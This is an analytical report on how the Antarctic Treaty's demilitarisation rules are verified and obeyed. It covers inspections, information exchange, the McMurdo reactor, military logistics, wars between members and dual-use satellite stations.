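In 1991 the consultative parties adopted a Protocol on Environmental Protection, which came into force in 1998. Its Article 14 provides for inspections to check that stations obey the protocol's rules, and governments normally combine these with inspections under the original treaty. Inspectors now check fuel tanks, sewage and rubbish as well as looking for weapons. Inspections also cover tourism, and in 2006 American observers inspected tour ships for the first time.

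The change affected who goes on inspections. Asked in the 2017 consultation to describe a good inspection team, several governments suggested an environmental expert, an operations manager, a scientist and a specialist in law or policy. Their longer list of useful skills included first aid and the care of historic huts, but nobody mentioned knowledge of weapons or military electronics.

Environmental inspections can still serve arms control. Someone who checks a station's fuel store and generators walks through most of its buildings and would notice an armoury. Environmental duties also give governments a reason to inspect when they don't suspect a violation, which may partly explain why inspections became more frequent. These inspections are less effective for dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, an ecologist may be unable to tell who uses a satellite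 antenna.

### The American inspection of February 2020

The American team that sailed on the icebreaker *Polar Star* in 2020 included security specialists from the State Department and the Coast Guard, alongside experts from the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Every member could collect information on any subject.

The team inspected five sites in the Ross Sea region: South Korea's Jang Bogo station, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station, a runway that Italy was building nearby, a protected natural area, and the Chinese station then under construction on Inexpressible Island. Most of the building there had been done since the last American visit in 2012. The Italian runway was also of practical interest to the Americans, because it could give aircraft an alternative when bad weather keeps them from landing at McMurdo, the main American base,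 about 200 miles away. Without it, they have to fly back to New Zealand.

All these sites are on land that New Zealand claims, but the United States did not tell New Zealand's government that inspectors were coming. This showed that a claim gives a state no say over inspections. By including the protected area, the team also showed that environmental protection does not close a place to observers.

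The inspectors had full access to the stations. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, and concluded that no station had violated the rule on peaceful use. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, but that alone does not break the treaty.

The team worried most that the new stations might call on McMurdo for help in an emergency. In its report, it encouraged the Chinese station to communicate more with its Italian and South Korean neighbours. It also "strongly encouraged" China to submit the final environmental evaluation for the station, where construction had begun in 2017. China did so in October 2021. The inspectors could not compel China to submit the document, and it may have planned to do so anyway, but a public request from another government made delay harder to defend.

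Muntean led the team and writes as an advocate of inspections, but Australian inspectors also reported on two of the sites, Jang Bogo and Inexpressible Island, which they had visited a month earlier, on 5 January. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* reports full access and compliance with the treaty. One of the inspectors recalled in the program's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast* that the team was "bristling with cameras" and met no restrictions anywhere.

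The finding about Inexpressible Island is good evidence that China was not hiding a weapons store there in early 2020. It is much weaker evidence about the finished station, which China opened as Qinling in February 2024, because inspectors who visit a building site cannot examine equipment that arrives later.

### The inspection of January 2026

The next American inspection took place six years later, from 16 to 20 January 2026, on the other side of the continent. The team visited Australia's Davis and Law stations, China's Zhongshan, India's Bharati and Russia's Progress. All but Davis are close together in the Larsemann Hills, an ice-free stretch of the East Antarctic coast. American inspectors had visited Zhongshan and Bharati in 2012, on one of the joint trips with Russia. Law and Progress were on the 2017 list of stations that nobody had inspected.

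The State Department said in a press statement on 22 January that the inspection's purpose was to check compliance with the treaty system, including the bans on military activity and mining. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, counts it as the sixteenth American inspection and reads it as a sign that the Trump administration would keep to established policy. Muntean also argues that the sixteen inspections demonstrate the treaty's value as a deterrent. They are evidence that the United States thinks inspections are worth paying for, but not that any government gave up a military plan because of them.

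Suspicion of China was part of the background. Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the administration believed China was militarizing some bases and had undeclared military personnel there, but he offered no evidence. An inspection could test part of this claim by comparing the people at Zhongshan with those China had declared, although a soldier posing as a technician would be hard to identify. Inspectors would have more trouble assessing Zhongshan's satellite equipment, which the Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, links to China's BeiDou navigation system.

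The United States presented its report at the Hiroshima meeting in May, and the parties "welcomed" it, according to the host's communiqué. The communiqué contains no findings, but China and Russia were both at the meeting, and a report that accused either of breaking the treaty would probably have been less well received. The minutes came out less than a month after the meeting, which may be a record for a body that negotiates in private (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*).

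### The failure of advance notification

With sixty inspections in almost sixty years, most stations still go unvisited in any given season. Advance notification should make up for this, because it costs far less than an inspection and covers the whole continent.

For decades governments sent this information in diplomatic notes. In 2012 they agreed to use an online database, the Electronic Information Exchange System, which the treaty's secretariat maintains. Each party files information before the Antarctic summer and an annual report afterwards. Parties also agreed to supply some details that the treaty does not require, such as their use of research rockets.

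The annual report for 2025–26 from MEXT (2026), Japan's science ministry, shows what a filing contains. Its entry for Syowa station gives the coordinates, elevation, maximum population (130) and medical facilities. The report also covers waste management and plans for fuel spills. The space for future research was still empty in June because the ministry had not yet settled the plan for its next expedition. It intended to complete it in the autumn, together with the notice of activities for 2026–27.

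Many governments report much less. At the 2023 Consultative Meeting it emerged that only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. The number of parties filing had fallen by a fifth over the decade, and most reports left out some of the required subjects. China filed nothing from 2017 to 2022, while it was building on Inexpressible Island, so the inspectors of 2020 had no current Chinese reports to compare with what they saw. China then filed for two consecutive seasons.

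The worst gap is in the section on military personnel and equipment, which concerns the treaty's main purpose. CSIS reports that almost no party fills it in. Some parties may have had nothing to declare, but the armed forces of several countries support their research programmes, so not every blank can be accurate. Because so few parties declare soldiers or military aircraft, an inspector who finds undeclared ones learns almost nothing about whether the state is hiding something.

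Bad software and paperwork explain some of this. Before the Hiroshima meeting, Japan's ambassador for Antarctic affairs, Hideki Uyama, said in CSIS's *Governing Antarctica in 2026* (2026) that the system needed to become easier to use. But a clumsy form does not explain why a government files nothing for five years, or why so many leave the same section empty. States gain little directly from filing, and nobody penalises them for leaving a section blank. Governments that use their armed forces for transport may also prefer not to draw attention to them.

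In Hiroshima the parties discussed improvements to the system and adopted a resolution on it, which recommends that consultative parties "redouble efforts" to exchange the information that the treaty and the environmental protocol already require. The resolution does not add a penalty or a deadline. The number of parties that complete the military section in the coming seasons will be a better test of whether it works.

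### Proposals for an international inspectorate

*The utility of inspections* recommends an independent inspectorate, a formal schedule of visits, and compulsory reporting and follow-up through the Consultative Meeting. An inspectorate could visit stations that national teams neglect and include inspectors from countries that lack their own ships and aircraft. The country running a station might find it harder to dismiss these inspectors' criticisms as a rival's opinion.

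The environmental protocol already allows the Consultative Meeting to appoint observers and set procedures for them. France pointed out in the 2017 consultation that the Meeting had never used this power, and thought that using it might help in choosing the right targets for inspection. Because the power comes from the protocol, such observers would mainly check compliance with environmental rules, and a state could dispute their right to look for weapons.

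The main argument for national teams is still the American one from the 1950s, that a suspected state could block a visit by a joint inspectorate. The United States also had in mind how difficult it had been to inspect jointly with other countries in the Korean War. Consensus can be hard to reach even on milder subjects. At the Hiroshima meeting, the overwhelming majority of parties supported special protection for the emperor penguin, but the meeting did not agree to it. A proposal to search a great power's station for military equipment would be far easier to block.

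An inspectorate would also depend on the treaty's secretariat in Buenos Aires, which has a staff of ten, eight of them full-time, and mostly handles documents and meetings. If all 29 parties had to approve the inspectorate's schedule, the stations would know long in advance when to expect a visit. The inspectorate would therefore work best as an addition to national inspections, used for environmental checks and for stations that nobody else visits.

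Follow-up is a more promising reform because no state would lose its right to inspect. Most governments that answered the question in 2017 wanted some way to review what happens after an inspection. Britain and France suggested that an inspected state could report two or three years later on what it had done. Norway proposed separating breaches of the treaty, which might need a formal process, from recommendations. The United States was more cautious, noting that a station's operators may have good reasons to disagree with inspectors. Neither Russia nor China took part in the consultation, and a compulsory system would need the consent of both.

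Other proposals would make inspections cheaper or more frequent. Press and McGee favour more aerial observation with new technology, partly so that states with few ships and aircraft can take part. Australia has suggested that countries inspect their neighbours' stations together to share the cost. CSIS recommends that the United States inspect every three to five years; US inspections in 2020 and 2026 were six years apart.

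CSIS also suggests that the United States carry out a joint inspection with China, as it did with Russia in 2012. This could improve relations between the two governments, but neither would learn much about the other, because partners normally inspect third countries' stations. In 2012, the American and Russian inspectors visited China's Zhongshan station and India's Bharati station, but not Russia's own Progress station in the same hills.

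## Compliance in Antarctica: a reactor, military personnel and wars between members

Some of the hardest questions about compliance have come from activities carried out openly. The US Navy ran a nuclear reactor at McMurdo for ten years and left radioactive gravel around it. Soldiers run many of the bases on the Antarctic Peninsula. Argentina and Britain, whose claims overlap there, went to war in 1982. In 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another consultative party.

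### The reactor at McMurdo

The navy wanted a reactor because fuel was expensive to deliver. Diesel that cost 12 cents a gallon in the United States was worth 40 cents at McMurdo and almost $6 at the South Pole, according to *Atomic energy for Antarctica* (Nielsen, 2024). Supporters of nuclear power expected it to cost about two-thirds as much as diesel power. The reactor was a 1.8-megawatt plant called PM-3A, which people at the station nicknamed "Nukey Poo". It reached Antarctica in December 1961 and began producing power the next year.

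Article V of the treaty bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, but running a power reactor is neither. A reactor keeps its chain reaction steady and uses the heat to make steam, whereas a bomb's uncontrolled reaction releases its energy almost instantly. *Beyond Article V* (McGee and Shibata, 2026) points out that Article V does not mention reactors, nuclear-powered ships or radioisotope generators, which draw electricity from radioactive decay. The United States could therefore run a reactor in Antarctica, provided that it did not dispose of the waste there.

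Article I did not prohibit PM-3A either. The reactor came from a military programme and a naval unit operated it, but it served a peaceful purpose, heating and lighting a research station. The Antarctic Sun (2010), the US Antarctic Program's newspaper, describes a sister plant at an Air Force radar station in Wyoming. Using PM-3A to power a military radar in Antarctica would have broken the treaty.

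The reactor's shielding caused much of the trouble. Thick concrete was impractical in the cold, so the builders packed crushed gravel around the tanks. The containment vessel cracked three times, and workers welded it shut each time, but shielding water had already soaked into the gravel. Slightly radioactive effluent also ran down a drain pipe into the soil. The plant stopped generating in September 1972, halfway through its planned twenty-year life. Inspections had found leaked coolant, which raised fears of corrosion. Repairs would have cost $1.5 million, and the plant needed 25 men to run it, so the navy spent $800,000 on dismantling it instead.

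The effluent raised a question under Article V. The naval unit decided that it had not necessarily broken the treaty, because the treaty does not define "radioactive waste". This was a weak defence, since an undefined term still has an ordinary meaning, and contaminated water discarded from a reactor would normally count as radioactive waste. The unit had a better point about quantity. Almost everything is slightly radioactive, so there must be some level below which a liquid does not count as radioactive waste. The treaty leaves each state to choose that level.

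The navy chose a strict standard for the clean-up. American standards covered air and water but not soil. According to Atomic Insights' *How Clean is Clean?*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, the closest rule was a transport limit of 2,000 picocuries per gram. The planners chose a limit of 10, near the lowest concentration they could detect. By 1979 the navy had shipped 12,200 tonnes of rock to Port Hueneme in California. The digging left a hole of about 9,000 cubic metres in the hillside. The contamination was low-level and mostly caesium-137, a product of nuclear fission. The reactor's fuel and components went to South Carolina.

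The United States decided for itself what counted as waste and when the site was clean. New Zealand, which claims the land, provided little independent check. In *‘No Antarctic nuclear spill’*, a newspaper report of August 1974, a New Zealander said that the United States had kept his government fully informed about the plant and that he had heard no suggestion of a harmful release. But decades later, New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) told people in its *Public Advisory* that the plant might have affected them if they had worked at McMurdo or at New Zealand's Scott Base, about 3 km away, although the US Department of Defense assessed the risk as low.

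The clean-up is some evidence that a state will spend heavily to comply with a treaty even when nobody can force it to. But the United States had called the conference that produced the treaty and had more to lose than most if others began to ignore it, so other states might not have been as strict.

Later agreements have closed part of the gap. A 1997 convention bars its parties from shipping spent fuel or radioactive waste south of 60° South for storage or disposal. The environmental protocol requires states to assess the impact of their activities in advance, and McGee and Shibata think a new reactor would almost certainly need the most demanding kind of assessment. But the parties have never applied these rules to a reactor. In 2020 Russia sent a nuclear-powered cargo ship, the *Sevmorput*, towards Antarctica with building materials for its Vostok station. The ship had mechanical trouble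 and never arrived. McGee and Shibata found no public record of an environmental assessment for the voyage, and nobody commented on the apparent lack of one at the 2021 treaty meetings. McGee and Shibata propose a resolution under which any use of nuclear power in Antarctica would be presumed to need an assessment. They expect a complete ban to fail because important consultative parties would oppose it.

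### Soldiers, supplies and bases

The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, runs the American programme in Antarctica. The Air Force, Navy, Army and Coast Guard support it through Operation Deep Freeze, the yearly military mission that has supplied the American stations since 1955. *MSC Concludes Operation Deep Freeze 2026 Cargo Operations in Antarctica* (Cannon, 2026) describes one delivery. In February 2026 a chartered cargo ship, the *Plantijngracht*, docked at McMurdo, and a US Navy cargo-handling battalion spent two weeks unloading 372 pieces of cargo, mainly containers of food and supplies. The ship left with rubbish, unwanted equipment and ice cores for American scientists.

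The negotiators wrote the exception for military personnel to allow this sort of work. The treaty bans manoeuvres, but a flight that carries scientists to their station does not become a manoeuvre because its crew gains experience of polar operations that would be useful in an Arctic war. It would be different if commanders added flights or landings that the research programme did not need.

Argentina and Chile use the exception more widely, because their armed forces run bases as well as supplying them. In 1982 the Argentine military ran seven of the country's eight permanent stations. Chile's army has the O'Higgins base, its navy has Prat and its air force has Frei. CSIS's *Science, Cooperation, and Winter Uniforms* reports that South American forces also carry out search and rescue, transport civilians and help other countries' scientists. The Argentine and Chilean navies run a joint patrol,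 which CSIS considers an effective way to build trust. In the 1940s both countries sent warships to the same waters to support rival claims.

CSIS also writes that the research at these bases helps to show that the soldiers are acting in the spirit of Article I. In Operation Deep Freeze the soldiers are there because of the science, but at some South American bases the science may partly serve to justify a military presence that the government wants for other reasons. *The Role of the Military in the Antarctic Policy*, a paper on Argentina, notes that the armed forces plan the country's yearly Antarctic campaign. It raises the possibility that, besides providing logistics, they are carrying out a "real occupation" connected with Argentina's territorial claim.

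Argentina has brought families to live in Antarctica. In 1978 an army officer's wife gave birth at Esperanza, the Argentine base at Hope Bay, where the 1952 shooting took place. Her child was the first person known to have been born on the continent. Under Article IV, neither the birth nor the base strengthens Argentina's claim, but governments also keep a presence in Antarctica to appeal to voters at home, and perhaps in case the treaty ends.

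The treaty does not define "military base", so the best evidence of one would be weapons, combat training, stores far larger than the station needs, or equipment that serves forces elsewhere. By these criteria, an army-run station whose unarmed soldiers maintain the generators and help with research is lawful, but a station where troops practised defending an airfield would not be, even if half its residents were scientists.

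An unarmed base that a government keeps mainly to hold territory falls between these cases. Its purpose is political and arguably not scientific, but it is hard to call the base a "measure of a military nature" if the soldiers there could not fight. The other parties have accepted such bases since the treaty came into force, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way parties apply a treaty can help to establish what it means. A government that now argued that any army-run station was a military base would have to explain why it had not objected for sixty years.

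### The war of 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982 and South Georgia the next day. Both lie north of 60° South, so the fighting there was outside the Antarctic Treaty area. But British scientists further south were vulnerable, because all their stations were on land that Argentina claimed and Argentina had an all-weather airstrip in Antarctica that could take large military transport aircraft.

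On 8 April the British embassy in Washington asked the United States to seek assurances from Argentina that it would leave these stations alone. Two days later American lawyers concluded that any military activity south of 60° South, including exercises, would violate the treaty unless it was in self-defence. The treaty contains no such exception, but the lawyers may have had in mind the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. On their reading, people at a station could presumably resist an attack, but that does not mean a state could bring in weapons beforehand.

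In a memorandum of 14 April, the Department of State put the chance of Argentine action in Antarctica at no more than one in ten, even if fighting broke out around the Falklands. The exception was if heavy naval losses drove Argentina to retaliate wherever it could. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 men. Argentina retaliated against the British fleet near the Falklands. No fighting took place south of 60° South, and neither country attacked the other's stations there.

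The treaty probably helped restrain Argentina. According to the memorandum, the treaty's other parties, including the Soviet Union, were likely to oppose an attack strongly, and under Article IV a captured station would do nothing for Argentina's claim. By wrecking the treaty, Argentina would also have lost its part in writing rules on fishing and mining that were likely to favour the existing members. But other reasons for restraint had little to do with the treaty. The stations had no military value, and an attack on unarmed scientists would have been widely condemned. Once the British fleet arrived, Argentina also had few ships and aircraft to spare.

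Events on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island about 60 km north of the treaty's boundary, suggest that the boundary mattered. Argentine forces landed there in late 1976 and set up a "scientific" base with up to 50 "technicians", according to History News Network's *National Archives*. The British government soon found out and protested, but it kept the base secret for fear of upsetting talks on sovereignty. The base stayed until British forces retook the island on 20 June 1982, six days after the Argentine surrender in the Falklands.

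If the island had been 60 km further south, Article IV would have prevented the base from strengthening Argentina's claim, and Britain could have sent inspectors without Argentina's permission. Because the island was outside the treaty area, Argentina could hope to gain from its presence, and Britain could remove the base only by negotiation or force. This is a single comparison, and Argentina might have behaved differently on the continent for other reasons. Still, the same government used research stations for territorial purposes on both sides of the treaty boundary, and only the station to the north led to a military operation.

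Argentina and Britain also kept working together in the treaty's meetings. Both took part in talks on rules for Antarctic mining, which opened in Wellington in June 1982, the month the fighting ended. The parties agreed on a text in 1988, after twelve sessions.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has affected Antarctic affairs mainly in the treaty's meetings. At the 2022 Consultative Meeting in Berlin, delegates from 25 states, including Ukraine, walked out during a Russian speech, according to Daily Maverick's *Battleground Antarctica*. Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* describes a meeting that continued its work despite sharp exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. Many delegations had instructions to limit or avoid contact with the Russians, which made compromise harder.

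Disputes over new consultative parties have had more lasting effects. Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that Ukraine has blocked Belarus, which supports Russia in the war, while Russia and China have blocked Canada. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, argues that opposition to one application made opposition to the other more likely. The official report of the 2024 meeting gave "current political circumstances" as a reason for the failure to agree on Belarus. Ferrada considers this the first time the official record showed the geopolitical context.

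Some of the objections have merit. A new consultative party must do "substantial" research in Antarctica, and Russia has pointed out that Canada has no dedicated infrastructure there. Canada can reply that it does not need a station, because the treaty lists a station or an expedition only as examples of such research. Other parties have questioned how accessible Belarus's research is and how much Belarus cooperates with countries other than Russia. Because both applications have weaknesses, a government can block either one for political reasons while citing scientific ones.

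At Hiroshima in May 2026, Japan tried to separate the cases. According to its communiqué, the parties considered each candidate "on its own merit". They admitted neither Canada nor Belarus. Türkiye had also applied and had strong support, but was not admitted either. All three can try again at the next meeting, in South Korea in May 2027. The deadlock slightly weakens arms control, because only consultative parties may send inspectors, and Canada could be a useful addition given its long experience of operating in the Arctic.

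There was also a dispute in Hiroshima over Leonid Pshenichnov, a Ukrainian marine biologist whom Russian authorities arrested in occupied Crimea in September 2025 and accused of treason. Since 1996 he had represented Ukraine in the commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean under a separate convention within the wider Antarctic system. According to *Antarctica case tightens* (Walters, 2026), he appears to be the first delegate in that system to be arrested by another participating state for his work there.

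An alleged copy of the charge sheet accused Pshenichnov of endangering Russia's chances of extracting oil and gas from the Antarctic continental shelf, even though the environmental protocol bans mining. The head of Ukraine's delegation said that by April 2026 this accusation was gone, and the main charge was that he had helped prepare a 2023 Ukrainian proposal to limit some trawlers' catch of krill, small crustaceans that many Antarctic animals eat. The commission had rejected the proposal.

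Russia says that Pshenichnov is a Russian citizen and that his case is not the commission's business. The head of Ukraine's delegation replies that Pshenichnov had to take a Russian passport after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014 and never stopped being Ukrainian. At Hiroshima, Ukraine demanded his immediate release and Russia disputed Ukraine's account (Jiji Press, *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*, 2026). The case split the treaty's members between the Global North and the Global South, according to Walters's *Hiroshima to Hazyview diplomacy cracks* (2026). In October Russia was still holding him in Simferopol, and Ukraine was worried about his health. TSN's *Росія понад рік тримає в полоні українського вченого* (2026) covered Ukraine's appeal to the commission.

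The arrest did not breach Article I, which concerns what states do in Antarctica, but it could still damage the treaty system. Scientists who advise their governments may become more cautious if another member can prosecute them for a proposal, particularly if they live in or travel to places where that member could arrest them. Russia and Ukraine have both stayed in the treaty, and neither has used the war as a reason to bring weapons to Antarctica.

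### No formal finding of a breach

No court or Consultative Meeting has formally found a party in breach of Article I, and the treaty makes such a finding very unlikely. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that no administrative body oversees how states carry out the treaty, and an accused state need not consent to a case before the International Court of Justice. Britain took its territorial disputes with Argentina and Chile to the Court in 1955, but the Court dropped both cases the following year because neither country accepted its jurisdiction. At a Consultative Meeting, an accused consultative party could block a finding against itself.

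The lack of a finding is therefore poor evidence that every state has always complied, and almost no evidence against small or arguable breaches, such as a few hidden rifles or an exercise that a government describes as safety training. Governments also have reasons not to complain about such breaches. An accusation could damage relations with a neighbour whose aircraft they may need in an emergency, and could draw attention to their own military staff.

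There are better grounds for thinking that nobody has built a missile site or stationed a combat force in Antarctica. Either would need regular shipments. Inspectors, staff at neighbouring stations or satellites would probably detect it. A rival government could publish the evidence without waiting for a court, and during the Cold War both superpowers would have had a strong motive to do so. No government has published evidence of such a site.

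## Satellite ground stations in Antarctica and the problem of dual use

Most suspicion in Antarctica today concerns dual-use equipment, especially satellite antennas. An antenna can stand in plain view at a research station, support useful science, and also help an army thousands of kilometres away. American officials have raised this worry about Chinese stations, and Russia makes a similar complaint about a Norwegian station in the Arctic.

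### Why satellite operators want polar stations

A satellite in a polar orbit passes near both poles on every circuit while the Earth turns beneath it, so over time it covers the whole planet. Weather satellites and many mapping and spy satellites use these orbits. They circle the Earth about 14 times a day, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway's space-related ground infrastructure*. A station near a pole has contact with the satellite on most or all of those circuits, while a station near the equator has contact on only a few, because the Earth's rotation carries it away from the satellite's path. SvalSat, at 78° North in Norway's Svalbard archipelago, can receive data on every pass (Small Wars Journal, 2026), although each pass lasts only a few minutes.

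Adding a second ground station near the opposite pole halves the time a polar-orbiting satellite waits to send down its data. The satellite circles the Earth in about 100 minutes, so it reaches Antarctica about 50 minutes after passing Svalbard. Kongsberg, the Norwegian company behind the operator KSAT, gives this interval for its stations at Svalbard and at Troll in Antarctica. The shorter wait gives forecasters fresher data. It would also help a navy looking for a ship, because the ship would have less time to move before the picture arrived.

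Navigation systems need Antarctica for a different reason. The four global systems are the American GPS, Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and the European Union's Galileo. A phone or a missile calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites, so it needs the exact position and clock reading of each one. A clock error of ten billionths of a second puts the measured distance off by three metres.

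To find such errors, operators put receivers, called reference stations, at precisely surveyed points. The stations compare the signals they receive with those they should receive, and the operators send corrections to the satellites. Each station can check only the satellites above its horizon, so the network has to be spread widely, and the far south has little land outside Antarctica.

It is unclear how much an Antarctic receiver improves a satellite navigation system. The Strategy Bridge's *The Delineation of Militarisation in Antarctica* predicts that a Chinese station there will make BeiDou more precise overall. But The Conversation's *Australia wants to install military technology in Antarctica* cites the security analyst Claire Young, who thought tests in Antarctica would make very little difference because China had already improved the system's accuracy through tests in other countries.

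### How one antenna can serve several purposes

The same weather data can help a research flight land safely and an air force plan a raid. Pincus and Marsh (2026), in *The Road to Space Runs through the Poles*, make the same point about navigation data, which armed forces can use for targeting. A reference station contributes to targeting indirectly, by making the whole navigation system slightly more accurate for missiles as well as for fishing boats and delivery vans.

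An antenna can also collect signals meant for someone else. During a launch, a rocket radios telemetry to the ground, which includes measurements of its engines, speed and position. A foreign government that records this telemetry can learn how well the rocket performs. A large dish built to track satellites could record some of it with a suitable receiver and different software. Intercepting telemetry, unlike receiving weather data, has little to do with research.

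### China's antennas at Qinling and Zhongshan

China has ordinary reasons to want antennas in Antarctica. It lies in the middle latitudes and has no polar territory. CSIS's 2023 study *Frozen Frontiers* reports that the Swedish Space Corporation, fearing military use, decided in 2020 not to renew the contracts that let China use its ground stations in Sweden, South America and Australia. Even a purely civilian space programme would then have had to look for other sites. China has since built a station at Río Gallegos in southern Argentina, but this is only at 51° South.

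China's Qinling station opened on 7 February 2024 on Inexpressible Island in the Ross Sea region. It covers more than 56,000 square feet (5,200 square metres), according to Newsweek's *Pole to Pole*, and the Polar Research Institute of China says it can take 80 researchers in summer and 30 in winter. China's 2018 draft environmental evaluation listed planned research ranging from oceanography and glaciology to space physics, AccuWeather reported.

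China disclosed its plan for antennas in public planning documents, which set aside a zone for research, observation and satellite antennas. The site map CSIS published came from an evaluation China had sent to the treaty's secretariat in 2021. CSIS's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station* reported that satellite images taken after the opening showed the frame of a large building going up in that zone, with the antennas not yet installed. By May 2026, Pincus and Marsh described the finished station as including a satellite ground station.

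The allegations about Qinling are inferences from this equipment and the station's location. CSIS argues that Qinling may be able to collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand, and telemetry from rockets launched there. New Zealand's Mahia launch site is about 4,000 km away, and a rocket at a height of 500 km is above the horizon only for stations within about 2,400 km. An antenna at Qinling would therefore miss the launch and could receive a rocket's signals only after it had flown far south. Many rockets from Mahia head towards polar orbits, so collecting their telemetry from Qinling is technically plausible, but CSIS offers no evidence that China has done so.

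Zhongshan, an older Chinese station on the East Antarctic coast, already has antennas that communicate with Chinese satellites. In February 2023 China announced plans to build new ground stations there. CSIS's *Great Power Competition Comes for the South Pole* warned that these could quickly be turned to military uses. The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, which was to build them, is a large state company that also makes missiles, and the US government has designated it a military entity. The choice of company is weak evidence of a military purpose, because the same few firms build much of China's civilian space equipment. When CSIS checked satellite images later in 2023, the new antennas were not yet up.

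CSIS also suggests that Zhongshan could collect intelligence on armed forces in the Indian Ocean, including those at the American and British base on Diego Garcia. The base is almost 7,000 km away, so ordinary radio traffic there would be far below Zhongshan's horizon. The station could intercept only shortwave radio or signals relayed by satellites, and China could also intercept those from ships or from its own territory.

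In its 2022 annual report on China's armed forces, the US Department of Defense assessed that China's dual-use technology and research in Antarctica were "likely intended, at least in part," to improve military capabilities. According to The Soufan Center's *A Geopolitical Blindspot* (2026), the same report named China's four older stations, including Zhongshan, as places that can serve as BeiDou reference stations. The 2024 report added that Chinese satellite stations in Antarctica could provide surveillance and intelligence. These passages are judgements about capability and probable motive, and they do not identify any particular antenna that China has used for a military task.

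The best evidence of China's motive is a 2020 textbook from its National Defense University, quoted by CSIS, which describes "military-civilian mixing" as the main way for great powers to achieve a military presence in the polar regions. This shows that Chinese military thinkers see research stations as useful for that purpose. It does not show that anyone has been ordered to use them that way, or what equipment is installed at Qinling.

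China describes its stations as scientific. When Qinling opened, the foreign ministry said the station would add to understanding of Antarctica, offer a platform for cooperation with other countries and advance peace in the region. China failed to file reports between 2017 and 2022, which made such assurances harder to check.

New technology may soon make the stations less dependent on large dishes. In October 2026 a Chinese expedition announced a successful test of domestically developed satellite internet linking the Arctic, Antarctica and the Tibetan plateau (*杨, 2026, China's satellite internet links Arctic, Antarctica, Qinghai-Tibet Plateau for first time*). Scientists could use such a service to send measurements home immediately, and an intelligence team could easily use it to move intercepted signals out of Antarctica. Pincus and Marsh expect that optical links between satellites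 may eventually reduce the need for polar ground stations, but only when many more satellites carry them.

### Norwegian, Russian and American equipment

Other countries had satellite receiving stations in Antarctica long before Qinling opened. The Strategy Bridge notes that Germany, Norway, Japan and the United States have operated them for decades, and that dual use became a public issue only when China began to build one.

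Norway's Troll station, at 72° South in Queen Maud Land, is the best-documented case. The Norwegian Polar Institute runs the research station, and KSAT runs TrollSat, a commercial ground station beside it. Customers value TrollSat especially for quick contact with new satellites in the critical period after launch. Troll also has a Galileo sensor station, which helps calculate the Galileo satellites' orbits and synchronise their clocks. China would use a BeiDou reference station for the same task.

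Norway differs from China in how openly it regulates the antennas. Its communications authority, Nkom, checks TrollSat regularly, and in November 2025 it did so remotely. Nkom (2026) concluded that the Norwegian stations it checked on Svalbard and in Antarctica largely followed the rules, but it found deviations at both SvalSat and TrollSat and is following them up. By publishing its own company's failings, Norway gives others some reason to trust it, although it is still checking itself.

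In 2022 Nkom refused to let an American weather satellite use SvalSat or TrollSat. Frontier India's *Amid hidden militarization charges, Norway rejects Svalbard satellite station's military use by* reports that the US Air Force was paying for the satellite and that the company's website described its goal as advancing military technology. *US, Turkish Satellites Denied Access to Norway's Svalbard Station Over Military Purposes (2022)*, a report from Russian state media, quotes a Nkom official as saying that the stations may not serve a satellite that functions "specifically for military purposes".

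Under this rule, the satellite's purpose matters more than the content of its data. The American satellite was going to photograph clouds, as civilian weather satellites do. Norway accepts the civilian ones even though air forces also use their pictures. The rule is fairly easy to apply, because a regulator can find out who paid for a satellite and what its owner has said about it.

Bård Wormdal, a Norwegian journalist who wrote a book on the subject, *The Satellite War*, thinks the rule leaves a large gap. In the Swedish magazine Folket i Bild, he accepts that much satellite data is open to everyone, but objects that military authorities keep the sharpest images for themselves and that Norway's regulators cannot see which data the stations receive. If he is right, a civilian-owned satellite could pass Nkom's test while doing some of its most valuable work for a military.

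Russia has GLONASS monitoring receivers at several of its Antarctic stations, including Progress, near Zhongshan. Pincus and Marsh also mention reports that the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, built a ground station at Progress for its Earth-observation satellites. Russia's armed forces rely on GLONASS, so any argument that a BeiDou receiver breaks the treaty applies to these receivers too.

The United States has a NASA dish at McMurdo that communicates with polar-orbiting satellites. The US military runs GPS and has monitoring sites on many friendly islands and continents, so it needs reference stations in Antarctica less than China or Russia does. No foreign regulator decides which satellites may use McMurdo. If the Air Force had taken its weather satellite there after Norway's refusal, Article I of the Antarctic Treaty would still have applied, but American officials alone would have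 decided whether the plan complied.

### Whether military use of data breaks the treaty

The negotiators wrote Article I before any navigation satellite was in service. It bans "measures of a military nature" but does not mention data.

On a strict reading, an antenna becomes a military measure if it makes a real contribution to armed forces, whoever operates it. The security scholar Bateman comes close to this view in *Is Antarctica demilitarised?* (2013), arguing that Antarctica is no longer demilitarized if the term military measure is read broadly. Civilian scientists and contractors can do military research, so the absence of uniforms is little evidence that the research is nonmilitary. Bateman was most concerned that bases might help to control offensive weapons, but qualifies this position by accepting that military operations do not necessarily breach a rule on peaceful purposes.

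Muntean also reads Article I broadly, as a ban on every non-peaceful use of the continent. But Muntean's paper for CSIS does not call navigation receivers unlawful. It recommends that the United States study the GPS, GLONASS, BeiDou and Galileo equipment in Antarctica and assess its risks.

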